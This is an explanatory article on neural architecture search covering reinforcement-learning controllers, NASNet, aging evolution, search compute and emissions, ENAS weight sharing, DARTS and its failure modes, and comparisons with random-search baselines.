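# Neural architecture search: automating network design with reinforcement learning and evolution

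## How a network learned to design networks: Zoph and Le's controller and NASNet

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses an algorithm, instead of a person, to choose the structure of a neural network. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, most of which multiply what they receive by a table of numbers called weights. Before training can set the weights, somebody has to choose the network's architecture: the number of layers, their sizes, the operations they carry out and the connections between them.

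Until the mid-2010s, neural network architectures were nearly always designed by researchers. Gradient descent trains a network's weights by changing each one slightly in the direction that lowers the error, but it can't choose the number of layers this way because a network can't go from nine layers to ten in small steps. To evaluate an architecture, a designer had to build it, train it for hours or days and measure its performance. In *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, Le and Zoph (2017) estimated that a typical ten-layer network has about 10<sup>10</sup> possible versions. They added that GoogLeNet, an image classifier designed at Google, where they worked, had taken many years of experiment and refinement.

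Programs were designing networks before Zoph and Le's controller. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, trace neuroevolution, which evolves networks through mutation and selection, back to 1989, when Miller and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to propose architectures and trained each one's weights in the usual way. The survey also divides any search into three parts, a division that *NAS-Driven Hardware Accelerator Exploration for Edge AI and Quantization Effects* (2026) still uses. The search space is the set of architectures the search may consider. The search strategy is the rule for choosing which one to try next. The third part is a method for estimating how good a candidate is, most simply by training it and measuring its accuracy on data held back from training.

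White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write the whole task as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here $a$ is an architecture from the search space $\mathcal{A}$, $w$ is its weights, and $L$ is the error on the training data or on the held-back validation data. The inner problem is an ordinary training run. Solving the outer problem requires solving the inner one for every candidate, which is why searches take so much computation. Limiting $\mathcal{A}$ to sensible candidates can make the outer problem easier, but Elsken and colleagues warn that this builds in a human bias that may keep the search from finding anything people don't already know.

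Three datasets recur in this work. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The version of ImageNet that researchers use for benchmarks has about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Penn Treebank is a small body of English text for testing language models, which are programs that predict the next word. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) gives the size of Penn Treebank as 929,000 training words with a vocabulary of 10,000.

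### The controller

Architecture search became a mainstream subject with Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their starting point was that an architecture can be written as a string. Convolutional layers, for example, slide small filters across an image, and each filter responds to one local pattern. The string for a network of these layers might begin with "filter height 3, filter width 5, 48 filters" for the first layer, followed by the same three items for each later layer.

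A recurrent network can produce such a string because it processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. Zoph and Le called theirs the controller. At each position, it gives a score, or logit, to every option on a fixed menu. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the program uses these to draw an option at random. That option becomes the input for the next position. The choice of a filter's width can therefore depend on the height just drawn and on all the layers before it.

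The controller also decides which earlier layers feed each new one. Such skip connections, which let a signal bypass the layers in between, were a feature of the best hand-made networks of the time. If $h_i$ is the controller's internal state at layer $i$, then

$$P(\text{layer } j \text{ feeds layer } i) = \text{sigmoid}\big(v^{\top} \tanh(W_{prev} h_j + W_{curr} h_i)\big)$$

where $v$, $W_{prev}$ and $W_{curr}$ are trainable weights of the controller. A separate random draw settles each possible connection. Some of the resulting strings describe networks that could not run, so Zoph and Le added repair rules: a layer with no input receives the image itself, layers whose output goes nowhere feed the final classifier, and zeros pad out layers of mismatched size.

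A program then builds the child network that the string describes and trains it from scratch. On CIFAR-10, each child trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 45,000 images, with another 5,000 held back for validation. The reward was the cube of the best validation accuracy from the last five epochs.

The remaining step is to improve the controller. Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this, because the reward depends on the controller's weights only by way of random draws and an entire training run, and nobody can differentiate through that. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, which needs only the probabilities of the choices and the reward that followed. For a batch of $m$ child networks, each specified by $T$ choices $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the estimated gradient is

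$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{(t-1):1};\theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights, $R_k$ is the reward of child $k$, and $b$ is a baseline, an exponential moving average of the accuracies of earlier architectures. If a child does better than the recent average, the update makes all the choices that led to it more likely. If it does worse, they become less likely.

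A single choice is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the controller gives two filter sizes equal probability, tries each once, and gets child networks with 90% and 94% accuracy. The rewards are 0.90³ = 0.729 and 0.94³ = 0.831. Let the baseline be their mean, 0.780, so that the two rewards lie about 0.051 below and above it. For a softmax over two equally likely options, the log-probability of the drawn option changes at a rate of +0.5 with its own logit and −0.5 with the other's. The gradient on the better option's logit is then

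$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5)(0.051) + (-0.5)(-0.051)\big] \approx +0.025$$

and on the worse option's logit it is −0.025. A plain step of size 1 along this gradient would raise the probability of the better filter from 50% to about 51.3%.

The baseline matters when the controller happens to sample only poor options. If it had drawn only the worse filter, the rule without a baseline would have raised that filter's logit by 0.36, because the reward of 0.729 is positive. With the baseline, the logit correctly falls by 0.025. Subtracting $b$ does not distort the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all options sum to one and the extra terms cancel. Cubing the accuracy stretches differences near the top of the scale, so a gap of 0.04 in accuracy becomes a gap of 0.10 in reward.

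In a real run, the signal is much weaker than in this example. A 15-layer network requires three menu choices per layer and 105 yes-or-no decisions about connections, and all 150 decisions receive a single reward. Good and bad choices in the same child network share that reward, so they can be separated only by averaging over many children. Elsken and colleagues observe that there is also no intermediate reward or new outside information between choices, which makes the problem closer to pulling one lever on an enormous slot machine than to playing a game move by move.

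The controller chose each layer's filter height, filter width and number of filters from four options each, giving 64 possible settings per layer. Fifteen layers allow 64<sup>15</sup> = 2<sup>90</sup> combinations, and the free choice of skip connections multiplies that by 2<sup>105</sup>, giving 2<sup>195</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>58</sup>, architectures. The CIFAR-10 search trained 12,800 of them, so it could succeed only if what the controller learned from those networks carried over to others it had never tried.

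### What the controller found

Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight child networks at a time. This kept 800 GPUs busy for about four weeks, according to a later account. They reported several networks, which differ in what the controller was allowed to choose. The table compares them with three versions of DenseNet, a hand-designed family in which every layer in a block feeds all the later ones.

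| Network | Layers | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no strides or pooling | 15 | 4.2 | 5.50% |
| Search, strides included | 20 | 2.5 | 6.01% |
| Search, two pooling layers added | 39 | 7.1 | 4.47% |
| The same, widened by hand | 39 | 37.4 | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, small | 100 | 7.0 | 4.10% |
| DenseNet, large | 100 | 27.2 | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC | 190 | 25.6 | 3.46% |

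Zoph and Le's best network had an error rate of 3.65%, slightly lower than the large DenseNet's 3.74%, and ran 1.05 times as fast. They made it by adding 40 filters to every layer of the controller's best design, which multiplied the number of parameters by five. The original design had about 7 million parameters and an error rate of 4.47%, while a small DenseNet of about the same size reached 4.10%. DenseNet-BC beat even the widened network, though Zoph and Le considered the comparison inexact because DenseNet-BC saves parameters with a kind of 1 × 1 convolution that their search did not use.

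The 15-layer network has many rectangular filters, which people seldom used, and larger filters towards the top. The skip connections the controller chose mattered. When Zoph and Le removed them all, the error rose from 5.50% to 7.97%, and when they instead connected every layer to every other, it rose only to 5.56%.

Zoph and Le made many choices by hand before and after the search. They fixed the type of layer, the activation function and the options the controller could choose from. They started with six-layer networks and added two layers after every 1,600 samples. For the 39-layer network, they placed the pooling layers at layers 13 and 24 and had the controller design only 13 units, each standing for a densely connected block of three layers. They took the training settings for the child networks from the DenseNet work. After the search, they tuned the winner's learning rate and other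 training settings with a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values.

On Penn Treebank the team searched for something smaller. A recurrent language model applies the same formula at every word, combining the new word $x_t$ with its memory $h_{t-1}$ of the text so far, and researchers call this formula a recurrent cell. The standard one was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which keeps a second memory $c_t$ for information that has to last. Zoph and Le laid the formula out as a tree. At each node the controller chose whether to add or multiply two inputs and which of four activation functions to apply, and at the end it chose where to attach the second memory. One small example of theirs computes

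$$a_0 = \tanh(W_1 x_t + W_2 h_{t-1}), \qquad a_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((W_3 x_t) \odot (W_4 h_{t-1})\big)$$

and then $h_t = \text{sigmoid}(\text{ReLU}(a_0 + c_{t-1}) \odot a_1)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The real search used trees with eight pairs of inputs where this example has two, a space of about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> cells. Zoph and Le ran it on 400 ordinary processors with a budget of 15,000 cells.

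The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous best model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 62 means its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 62 equally likely words. The cell also worked well on other tasks. It beat an LSTM of the same size at predicting text letter by letter, and when Zoph and Le replaced the LSTM in Google's translation system with it, without retuning, the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, rose by 0.5 points.

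The discovered cell lost its lead over the LSTM the next year. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that many reported gains came from better tuning rather than better architectures. They gave the LSTM and the discovered cell the same parameter budgets and the same automatic tuner. On Penn Treebank, with 24 million parameters, the discovered cell improved to a perplexity of 59.7, practically level with a one-layer LSTM at 59.5, but a four-layer LSTM reached 58.3. On WikiText-2, a corpus about twice as large that had not been used in the search, the LSTM led by 65.9 to 69.8. Melis and colleagues took the WikiText-2 result as a hint that the cell had been fitted to Penn Treebank, but said they would need to test deeper versions to be sure, since they had tried it with only one layer. In the same summer Merity, Keskar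 and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, brought a carefully regularised LSTM down to 57.3. The search had therefore found a cell about as good as the human-designed one but no better, which is still impressive for a program with no built-in knowledge of language.

### NASNet and the cell

The method worked on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank but did not scale to large ones. In *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues at Google estimated that searching directly on ImageNet would take many months. They got around this by changing the search space and leaving the rest of the method mostly as it was. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), they drew on hand-designed networks such as ResNet and Inception, which repeat one small motif many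 times. If good networks are repetitive, a search only needs to find the motif.

NASNet builds a network by stacking copies of two kinds of cell, each a small block of operations. A normal cell keeps the height and width of its input, and a reduction cell halves both. Copies of the same cell share a structure, but each has its own weights.

The controller assembles a cell out of five blocks, each of which takes five choices:

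1. an input, which may be the output of either of the two preceding cells or of an earlier block in the same cell;
2. a second input from the same list;
3. an operation to apply to the first input;
4. an operation to apply to the second;
5. a way to combine the two results, by adding them or by laying them side by side.

The cell joins any outputs left unused at the end and passes them on. Designing two cells of five blocks, with five choices per block, takes 50 decisions, compared with 150 for a 15-layer network in the older space. According to Elsken and colleagues, the team in practice always added the two results in each block, which leaves 40 decisions. White and colleagues put the size of the space at 10<sup>35</sup> architectures, which is more than twenty orders of magnitude below the older figure but still far too many to search exhaustively.

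The search ran for four days on about 500 GPUs. It used proximal policy optimisation, a newer reinforcement-learning rule that the team found faster and more stable than REINFORCE. CIFAR-10 served as a proxy task because it required less computation than ImageNet. To reduce computation further, the team gave each child network only two normal cells between reductions and trained it for 20 epochs. After 20,000 children, they trained the best 250 to convergence and picked the winner from those.

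Transfer worked because the description of a cell doesn't refer to the depth of the network or the size of the image. ImageNet pictures in these experiments were 299 or 331 pixels a side, compared with 32 for CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet network needs more reduction cells to shrink them. A harder task calls for more normal cells and more filters. People can set the numbers of cells and filters by hand without changing the design of the cell. In the older search space, the controller produced one complete network with a particular number of layers, so a bigger problem would have required a new search. The team reused only the architecture from CIFAR-10 on ImageNet and trained all the weights again from scratch.

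The largest network, NASNet-A, classified 82.7% of ImageNet's validation images correctly on its first guess (top-1 accuracy), using 23.8 billion multiply-add operations per image. The best published hand-made network scored 81.5%. SENet, a human design not yet published, also reached 82.7% but used 42.3 billion operations. A small version of NASNet meant for phones scored 74.0%, while MobileNet and ShuffleNet, hand-made mobile networks that used about as much computation, scored 70.6% and 70.9%. This result was stronger than the 2016 one because the networks found by search led at several sizes and on a dataset not used in the search.

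Not all of that lead came from the architecture. While training NASNets, the team developed a new regularisation method, ScheduledDropPath, which randomly switches off paths inside the cells, more often as training goes on. They reported that it significantly improved final accuracy on both datasets, and the older networks in the comparison were trained without it. The results on CIFAR-10 were close. With cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, NASNet-A had an error of 2.40%, against 2.56% for Shake-Shake, the best hand-designed rival. Without cutout, Shake-Shake was ahead, with 2.86% against 2.97%.

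The cell space also contained more human knowledge than the 2016 space. The team chose the 13 available operations because they were common in published work on convolutional networks, so the controller could combine known operations but not invent new ones. The team also designed the overall layout and set the rule that doubles the number of filters whenever the image shrinks. Each cell could use the outputs of the two cells before it, which made skip connections easy to form. When the controller picked a separable convolution, a type that needs less computation and treats each channel of the image separately before mixing them, the program applied it twice because the team had noticed that this helped. The team had also used preliminary experiments to shape the space before the large search began.

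Some of these decisions had little effect. In *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022) studied the cells of the DARTS space, a later and widely used descendant of NASNet's. Zoph and colleagues had reported that searching for a separate reduction cell was worthwhile. In the DARTS space, Wan and colleagues replaced the reduction cell of 30 random architectures with a copy of the normal cell, retrained them, and saw no significant change in accuracy. They also examined 2,589 of the best architectures from a collection that more than ten search methods had helped produce. Only three of the seven available operations mattered much: skip connections and two sizes of separable convolution. The arrangements responsible for good performance resembled patterns familiar from hand-made networks. Wan and colleagues did not test NASNet's own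 space, which is larger, but its successor clearly showed the bias that Elsken and colleagues had warned of.

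## Evolution, the cost of search, and sharing weights to reduce it

Training NASNet's controller required a reinforcement-learning algorithm with its own settings to tune. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) replaced the controller with an evolutionary algorithm in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, but kept the NASNet search space, the CIFAR-10 proxy task and the budget of 20,000 child networks.

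Their method, aging evolution, starts by training 100 random architectures, which form the population. It then repeats a short loop:

1. draw 25 models at random from the population;
2. take the most accurate of them as the parent;
3. copy the parent's architecture and make one random change, called a mutation;
4. train the resulting child from scratch for 25 epochs and measure its validation accuracy;
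5. add the child to the population and delete the oldest model.

Many machines run this loop at the same time, and each can pick a new parent as soon as it finishes training its current model. Some older evolutionary methods trained a whole generation before starting the next, so machines whose models trained quickly sat idle until the slowest had finished.

There are two main mutations. Both start by randomly picking one of the two cells, one of its five blocks and one of the block's two inputs. The hidden-state mutation connects that input to a different earlier output in the cell, without creating a loop. The op mutation keeps the connection but changes the operation applied to the input, for example from a separable convolution to max pooling. In 5% of cycles, the program trains an unchanged copy of the parent.

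The usual form of this algorithm deletes the worst model in the sample, so a good model can survive for the whole experiment. This is risky because training is noisy. The same architecture reaches slightly different accuracies when trained from different random starting weights, so the top score in a population may be partly due to luck. The best of 100 models appears in a random sample of 25 (drawn with replacement) about 22% of the time. Under the usual rule, a lucky model that no other model overtakes would produce children at that rate for thousands of cycles. Under aging evolution, it is removed after 100 cycles, with about 22 children. Its architecture can last longer only through descendants, each of which has to score well in a new training run.

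Real and colleagues offered this account as speculation, then tested it on an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noisy scoring. Aging evolution did better there and in most of their small experiments on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They did not run the comparison at full scale.

The best cell from the evolution runs became AmoebaNet-A. With 86.7 million parameters, it reached 82.8% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as NASNet-A's 82.7% with 88.9 million. Real and colleagues then added filters until memory ran out. At 469 million parameters and 4.5 times the computation per image, accuracy rose to 83.9%, a record at the time. Both networks used the same cell, so the 1.1-point gain came from size rather than the search.

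### The bill

The three large searches used the following hardware. The last column divides the total by the number of child networks trained.

| Search | GPUs | Days | GPU-days | GPU-hours per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | 800 (K40) | 28 | 22,400 | 42 |
| NASNet | 500 (P100) | 4 | 2,000 | 2.4 |
| AmoebaNet, one evolution run | 450 (K40) | about 7 | 3,150 | 3.8 |

Zoph and colleagues label the first two totals as GPU-hours in a footnote, but 800 GPUs running for 28 days is 22,400 GPU-days, so the label understates the compute by a factor of 24. The amount of computation in a GPU-day also depends on the GPU. NASNet ran on P100s, which are faster than K40s, so its lower total does not show that reinforcement learning needed less compute than evolution. The AmoebaNet figure covers a single run, but Real and colleagues made five and took AmoebaNet-A from the best,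 which brings the total for evolution to about 15,750 GPU-days.

Counting arithmetic operations makes it possible to compare training runs on different chips. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated these counts for well-known training runs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day, or about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. For Zoph and Le's search, OpenAI multiplied 12,800 networks by 50 epochs, 50,000 images and 10 billion multiply-adds per image, then by six to count additions and multiplications separately and to include the backward pass of training. This gave 22 petaflop/s-days. A second estimate, from the number of GPUs and an assumed 33% utilisation, gave 31, so the two agree within the factor of two or three that OpenAI aimed for. OpenAI estimated 0.089 petaflop/s-days for the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture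 behind later language models, which is about 1/250 of the first estimate for the search.

OpenAI was interested in architecture search partly because it runs well in parallel. Spreading one training run over more chips had brought diminishing returns, since the chips must keep combining their results. Child networks can train separately, and each needs to send back only its accuracy. OpenAI listed architecture search among the approaches that had greatly raised the limits on parallel computing in 2016 and 2017, at least for some applications. It added that these gains could in principle be multiplied by the gains from training each network in parallel.

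Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that a search for a better Transformer had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO<sub>2</sub> equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car including fuel. They worked from the published number of training steps and assumed ordinary GPUs, an average data centre and average US electricity. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, had access to the details because their co-author David So had led the search at Google. They put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes after clean-energy purchases, 88 times lower. Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* attributes a factor of 18.7 to the search's use of small proxy models, which the earlier estimate had treated as full-sized,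 and a factor of about 5 to Google's efficient hardware and data centres. Some later papers made the error worse by quoting the search estimate as the emissions from training the model it found, although the search emitted about 1,300 times as much as that training.

### ENAS: one set of weights for all candidates

All three large searches trained thousands of networks, measured each one's accuracy once and discarded its weights. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) saw this as the main waste. Their method, ENAS, keeps the weights and lets every candidate use them, which is known as weight sharing.

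ENAS represents the whole search space as one large graph. The nodes are places where an operation can happen, and the edges are all the connections that any candidate architecture could have. A single architecture is a subgraph, a selection of these operations and edges. Each possible operation or connection has one set of weights, shared by every architecture that includes it.

Sharing is simplest in the recurrent cell, where ENAS stores one set of weights for each pair of nodes, used for the connection from the earlier node to the later one. If two candidate cells both connect node 1 to node 2, they use the same weights for that connection, even if they differ everywhere else. The search used cells of 12 nodes, which form 66 pairs, so about 10<sup>15</sup> possible cells share 66 sets of connection weights, plus those for the input.

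A controller like Zoph and Le's still proposes the architectures. ENAS trains the shared weights and the controller in turn:

- **Shared weights.** With the controller fixed, ENAS makes one pass through the training data. For each small batch of examples, the controller draws an architecture, and gradient descent updates only the weights that this architecture uses. Pham and colleagues found that one architecture per batch was enough.
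- **Controller.** With the weights fixed, the controller takes about 2,000 steps of REINFORCE. On CIFAR-10, the reward for an architecture is its accuracy on one batch of validation images, which takes a moment to compute because the weights already exist.

At the end of the search, ENAS samples several architectures from the controller, scores each on a single validation batch, and gives only the best one a full training run from scratch.

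On one GTX 1080Ti, a consumer graphics card, ENAS took 11.5 hours to search for image cells and about 10 to search for a recurrent cell. Pham and colleagues reported that this was more than 1,000 times fewer GPU-hours than standard architecture search. The image cells reached an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10 with cutout, against 2.65% for a NASNet-A of similar size. Pham and colleagues attributed the gap to the last stage of the NASNet search, in which the team fully trained 250 finalists before choosing one. On Penn Treebank, the recurrent cell reached a perplexity of 55.8, below the 62.4 of Zoph and Le's cell, although the ENAS model was trained with an additional weight penalty.

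Sharing weights reduces computation but introduces a new source of error. A shared filter has to work reasonably well in many architectures, so it may suit some better than others. A candidate can therefore score badly with the shared weights even though it would do well with its own. Pham and colleagues recognised that candidates might use the weights differently, but were encouraged by research on transfer learning, in which weights trained for one task often work on another with little change. Training the winner from scratch gives it weights of its own, but the search may already have rejected a better candidate.

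### DARTS: search by gradient descent

ENAS still chose among separate architectures by trial and error. *DARTS* (differentiable architecture search; Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) removed the controller and made the choice of architecture adjustable by gradient descent.

DARTS also searches for a cell. During the search, however, each connection, or edge, in the cell applies all the candidate operations at once and passes on a weighted mixture of their outputs. Every operation $o$ on an edge has a score $\alpha_o$, and a softmax turns the scores into mixture weights:

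$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} p_o\, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}$$

A small change in a score changes the mixture slightly, so the error has a gradient with respect to the scores. The set of all scores, $\alpha$, represents the architecture.

Take an edge with three candidates: a separable convolution with score 1, a skip connection with score 0.5 and max pooling with score 0. The exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 5.37, so the mixture weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 after rounding. If the three operations output 2, −1 and 4 at some point in the image, the edge passes on

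$$0.51 \times 2 + 0.31 \times (-1) + 0.19 \times 4 \approx 1.5$$

When the search ends, DARTS reduces each edge to one operation by applying an argmax, which keeps the operation with the highest score. Here that is the convolution, so the edge now outputs 2. This discards about half of the mixture, including a skip connection that carried nearly a third of the weight. DARTS also keeps only the two strongest inputs to each node of an image cell. The resulting architecture is then given new weights and trained in full.

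Learning the scores is the same nested problem as before, with $\alpha$ in place of a discrete architecture. The outer level adjusts the scores to lower $L_{\text{val}}$, and the inner level trains the weights $w$ to lower $L_{\text{train}}$. Liu and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images in half, using one half for the weights and the other for the scores. When they instead trained the weights and scores together on all the images, the error of the final network rose from 2.76% to 3.56%, probably because the scores overfitted.

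Solving the inner problem exactly would require a complete training run before every change to the scores. DARTS approximates the fully trained weights with the result of a single training step of size $\xi$ from the current ones, and updates the scores along

$$\nabla_{\alpha} L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),\, \alpha\big)$$

It then takes an ordinary training step on $w$ and repeats. Looking one step ahead matters because a change in the architecture also changes which weights are best. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has one score and one weight:

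$$L_{\text{train}} = (w - \alpha)^2, \qquad L_{\text{val}} = \alpha w - 2\alpha + 1$$

The best weight is always $w = \alpha$. Substituting it gives a validation loss of $(\alpha - 1)^2$, which is lowest at $\alpha = 1$. If the search treats $w$ as fixed ($\xi = 0$), the gradient for $\alpha$ is $w - 2$. This equals −1 at the optimum, so the search continues to $\alpha = 2$, where the loss is 1 instead of 0. With $\xi = 0.5$, a single training step moves $w$ exactly to $\alpha$. The gradient becomes $2\alpha - 2$, which is zero at the optimum.

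Training a real network takes far more than one step, so the method is an approximation, and Liu and colleagues knew of no guarantee that it converges. The look-ahead still helped in practice, giving an error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10, against 3.00% for the faster version with $\xi = 0$.

The table gives CIFAR-10 errors for small networks, all trained with cutout, and the search costs that Liu and colleagues list.

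| Cell | Search cost (GPU-days) | Parameters (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 3.3 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.8 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, $\xi = 0$ | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.00% |
| DARTS, one-step look-ahead | 4 | 3.3 | 2.76% |

The compute figures for DARTS cover four searches each, but leave out one more GPU-day for choosing among the four results. Some of the remaining differences came from training. When Liu and colleagues retrained NASNet-A with their own code, its error was 2.83%, slightly worse than DARTS. On ImageNet, with networks small enough for phones, the DARTS cell had an error of 26.7%, within about a point of the cells found with much more compute (26.0% for NASNet-A and 25.5% for AmoebaNet-A).

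Its language results had the same weakness as Zoph and Le's. The recurrent cell reached a perplexity of 55.7 on Penn Treebank, the dataset used for the search, but on WikiText-2 it reached only 69.6, worse than the 65.9 of the tuned LSTM from Melis and colleagues.

### How DARTS fails

Liu and colleagues warned that the mixture and the final architecture might not match. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, showed that this mismatch could be serious. They ran DARTS unchanged on smaller versions of its search space, which should have been easier to search. In one, every edge had only two options, a separable convolution or a skip connection. DARTS selected skip connections almost everywhere. These have no weights to train, so the resulting cells could learn little, and the average CIFAR-10 error was 4.42%. In another, the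 options were the convolution and an operation that replaced its input with random noise, and DARTS selected the noise on five of eight edges.

The validation error of the DARTS mixture kept falling while the architectures derived from it got worse. Zela and colleagues saw this clearly in a space of only 81 architectures, all of which they had trained beforehand. DARTS came close to the best one, then moved away from it after about 40 epochs.

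Zela and colleagues traced the problem to the shape of the validation loss around the scores that DARTS had found. Small changes to the scores raise the loss steeply in a sharp minimum but hardly affect it in a flat one. The argmax makes a large change, from a mixture to a single operation, so it can do much more damage in a sharp minimum. They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Across 24 architectures from one of the spaces, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.87 with test error. Searches that ended in flat regions never lost much accuracy at the argmax.

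This suggested several repairs:

- **Early stopping.** The search tracks the eigenvalue and stops when it has grown by more than a third in five epochs, then returns the architecture from before the rise. In the space with only convolutions and skip connections, this cut the average error from 4.42% to 3.41%.
- **Stronger regularisation.** A larger penalty on big weights, or more random masking of images and paths during the search, keeps the scores in flatter regions. One variant raises the regularisation automatically whenever the eigenvalue starts to climb.
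- **RobustDARTS.** Liu and colleagues had already run DARTS four times and kept the best result. RobustDARTS gives each of the four runs a different strength of regularisation. Zela and colleagues recommended this version because it is the simplest to implement and usually worked best.

In the space with the noise operation, RobustDARTS with a weight penalty reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 7.20% to 3.56%. On the full DARTS space, it made almost no difference for CIFAR-10 (2.95% against 2.91%), the dataset on which Liu and colleagues had developed DARTS, but it reduced the CIFAR-100 error from 20.58% to 18.01%. This suggests that the original settings were tuned to one dataset. In one of the 12 small test problems, however, the weight-penalty version did slightly worse than plain DARTS.

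Researchers are still working on the central approximation in DARTS. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, divide the field into methods that sample architectures, such as evolution and reinforcement learning, and methods that treat the nested problem mathematically, usually with gradients. They conclude that the mathematical methods are generally more accurate and more efficient. They compare results from separate studies, so differences in training and search space may explain part of the advantage. They also favour their own mathematical method, which uses second derivatives of the training loss to update architecture and weights together, so that the weights stay optimal as the architecture changes. That would remove the error from taking only one training step, but a search over mixtures would still have to turn its result into a single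 architecture.

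## Does the search beat random choice?

A search that tries thousands of architectures and keeps the best will find a good one even if it learns nothing. To show that reinforcement learning, evolution or gradient descent helps, researchers compare it with random choice in the same search space. Some use random search, which draws many architectures, scores them and keeps the best. Others use random sampling, which trains randomly drawn architectures without selecting among them. This measures the quality of the average architecture, which a method can beat and still do worse than random search.

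### The case for learned search

Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search on Penn Treebank, checking the best cells from each after every 400 models. The controller's top cell was better, and the average of its top cells was much better.

For NASNet, Zoph and colleagues replaced the controller's choices with uniformly random ones. The best model from reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10, and the averages of the top 5 and top 25 models were also higher. But they described random search as only "slightly worse", with a smaller gap than in the 2016 work, and attributed this to a well-constructed search space. The one-point gap is in validation accuracy after 20 epochs, long before the networks had finished training, so it may overstate the difference between the final networks.

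Real and colleagues ran the most careful of these comparisons. They gave evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five runs each, with 20,000 models per run and the same code for building, training and scoring them. Evolution improved fastest at first, but reinforcement learning had caught up by the end, and both finished ahead of random search. Real and colleagues then enlarged the best models from each run and trained them for longer. The evolved networks were still more accurate than random ones that needed a similar amount of computation. The researchers acknowledged that random search might catch up if it ran for a very long time.

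### Stronger random baselines

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, called the comparison by Real and colleagues thorough but noted that its random search gave every candidate the same amount of training, even though methods that stop poor candidates early were already known to be orders of magnitude faster. Other papers had used much weaker baselines. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random architecture, and Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with 8 random architectures on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10.

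Li and Talwalkar tested two stronger baselines in the DARTS search space. One was random search with early stopping, using the ASHA algorithm. ASHA trains every random architecture for one epoch, then continues the best quarter to four epochs, the best quarter of those to 16, and so on, up to 300. If the search starts with 256 architectures, 64 reach four epochs, 16 reach 16, four reach 64 and one reaches 256. The total is 1,024 epochs if each architecture continues from where it stopped, compared with 65,536 for training all 256 architectures for 256 epochs. On CIFAR-10, ASHA tried more than 700 architectures in 9 GPU-days, an average of about 19 GPU-minutes each, compared with about four GPU-hours for a full evaluation.

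The other baseline was random search with weight sharing, essentially ENAS with random draws in place of the controller. Once the shared weights are trained, the method uses them to score 2,000 new random architectures on Penn Treebank or 5,000 on CIFAR-10, then retrains the best one from scratch. Like Liu and colleagues, Li and Talwalkar ran the search four times and kept the best result.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | GPU-days | Penn Treebank perplexity | GPU-days |
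|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 | 55.9 | 2 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 9 | 56.4 | 2 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 9.7 | 55.5 | 1.25 |
| Random baseline from the DARTS paper | 3.29% | 4 | 59.4 | 2 |

The CIFAR-10 errors are averages over ten training runs of the chosen architecture. On that task, DARTS beat random search with weight sharing by 0.07 percentage points, less than the 0.12-point standard deviation between its own runs. On Penn Treebank, random search with weight sharing did better than DARTS. Random search with early stopping did worse than DARTS on both tasks, but the gap was much smaller than the DARTS paper had suggested.

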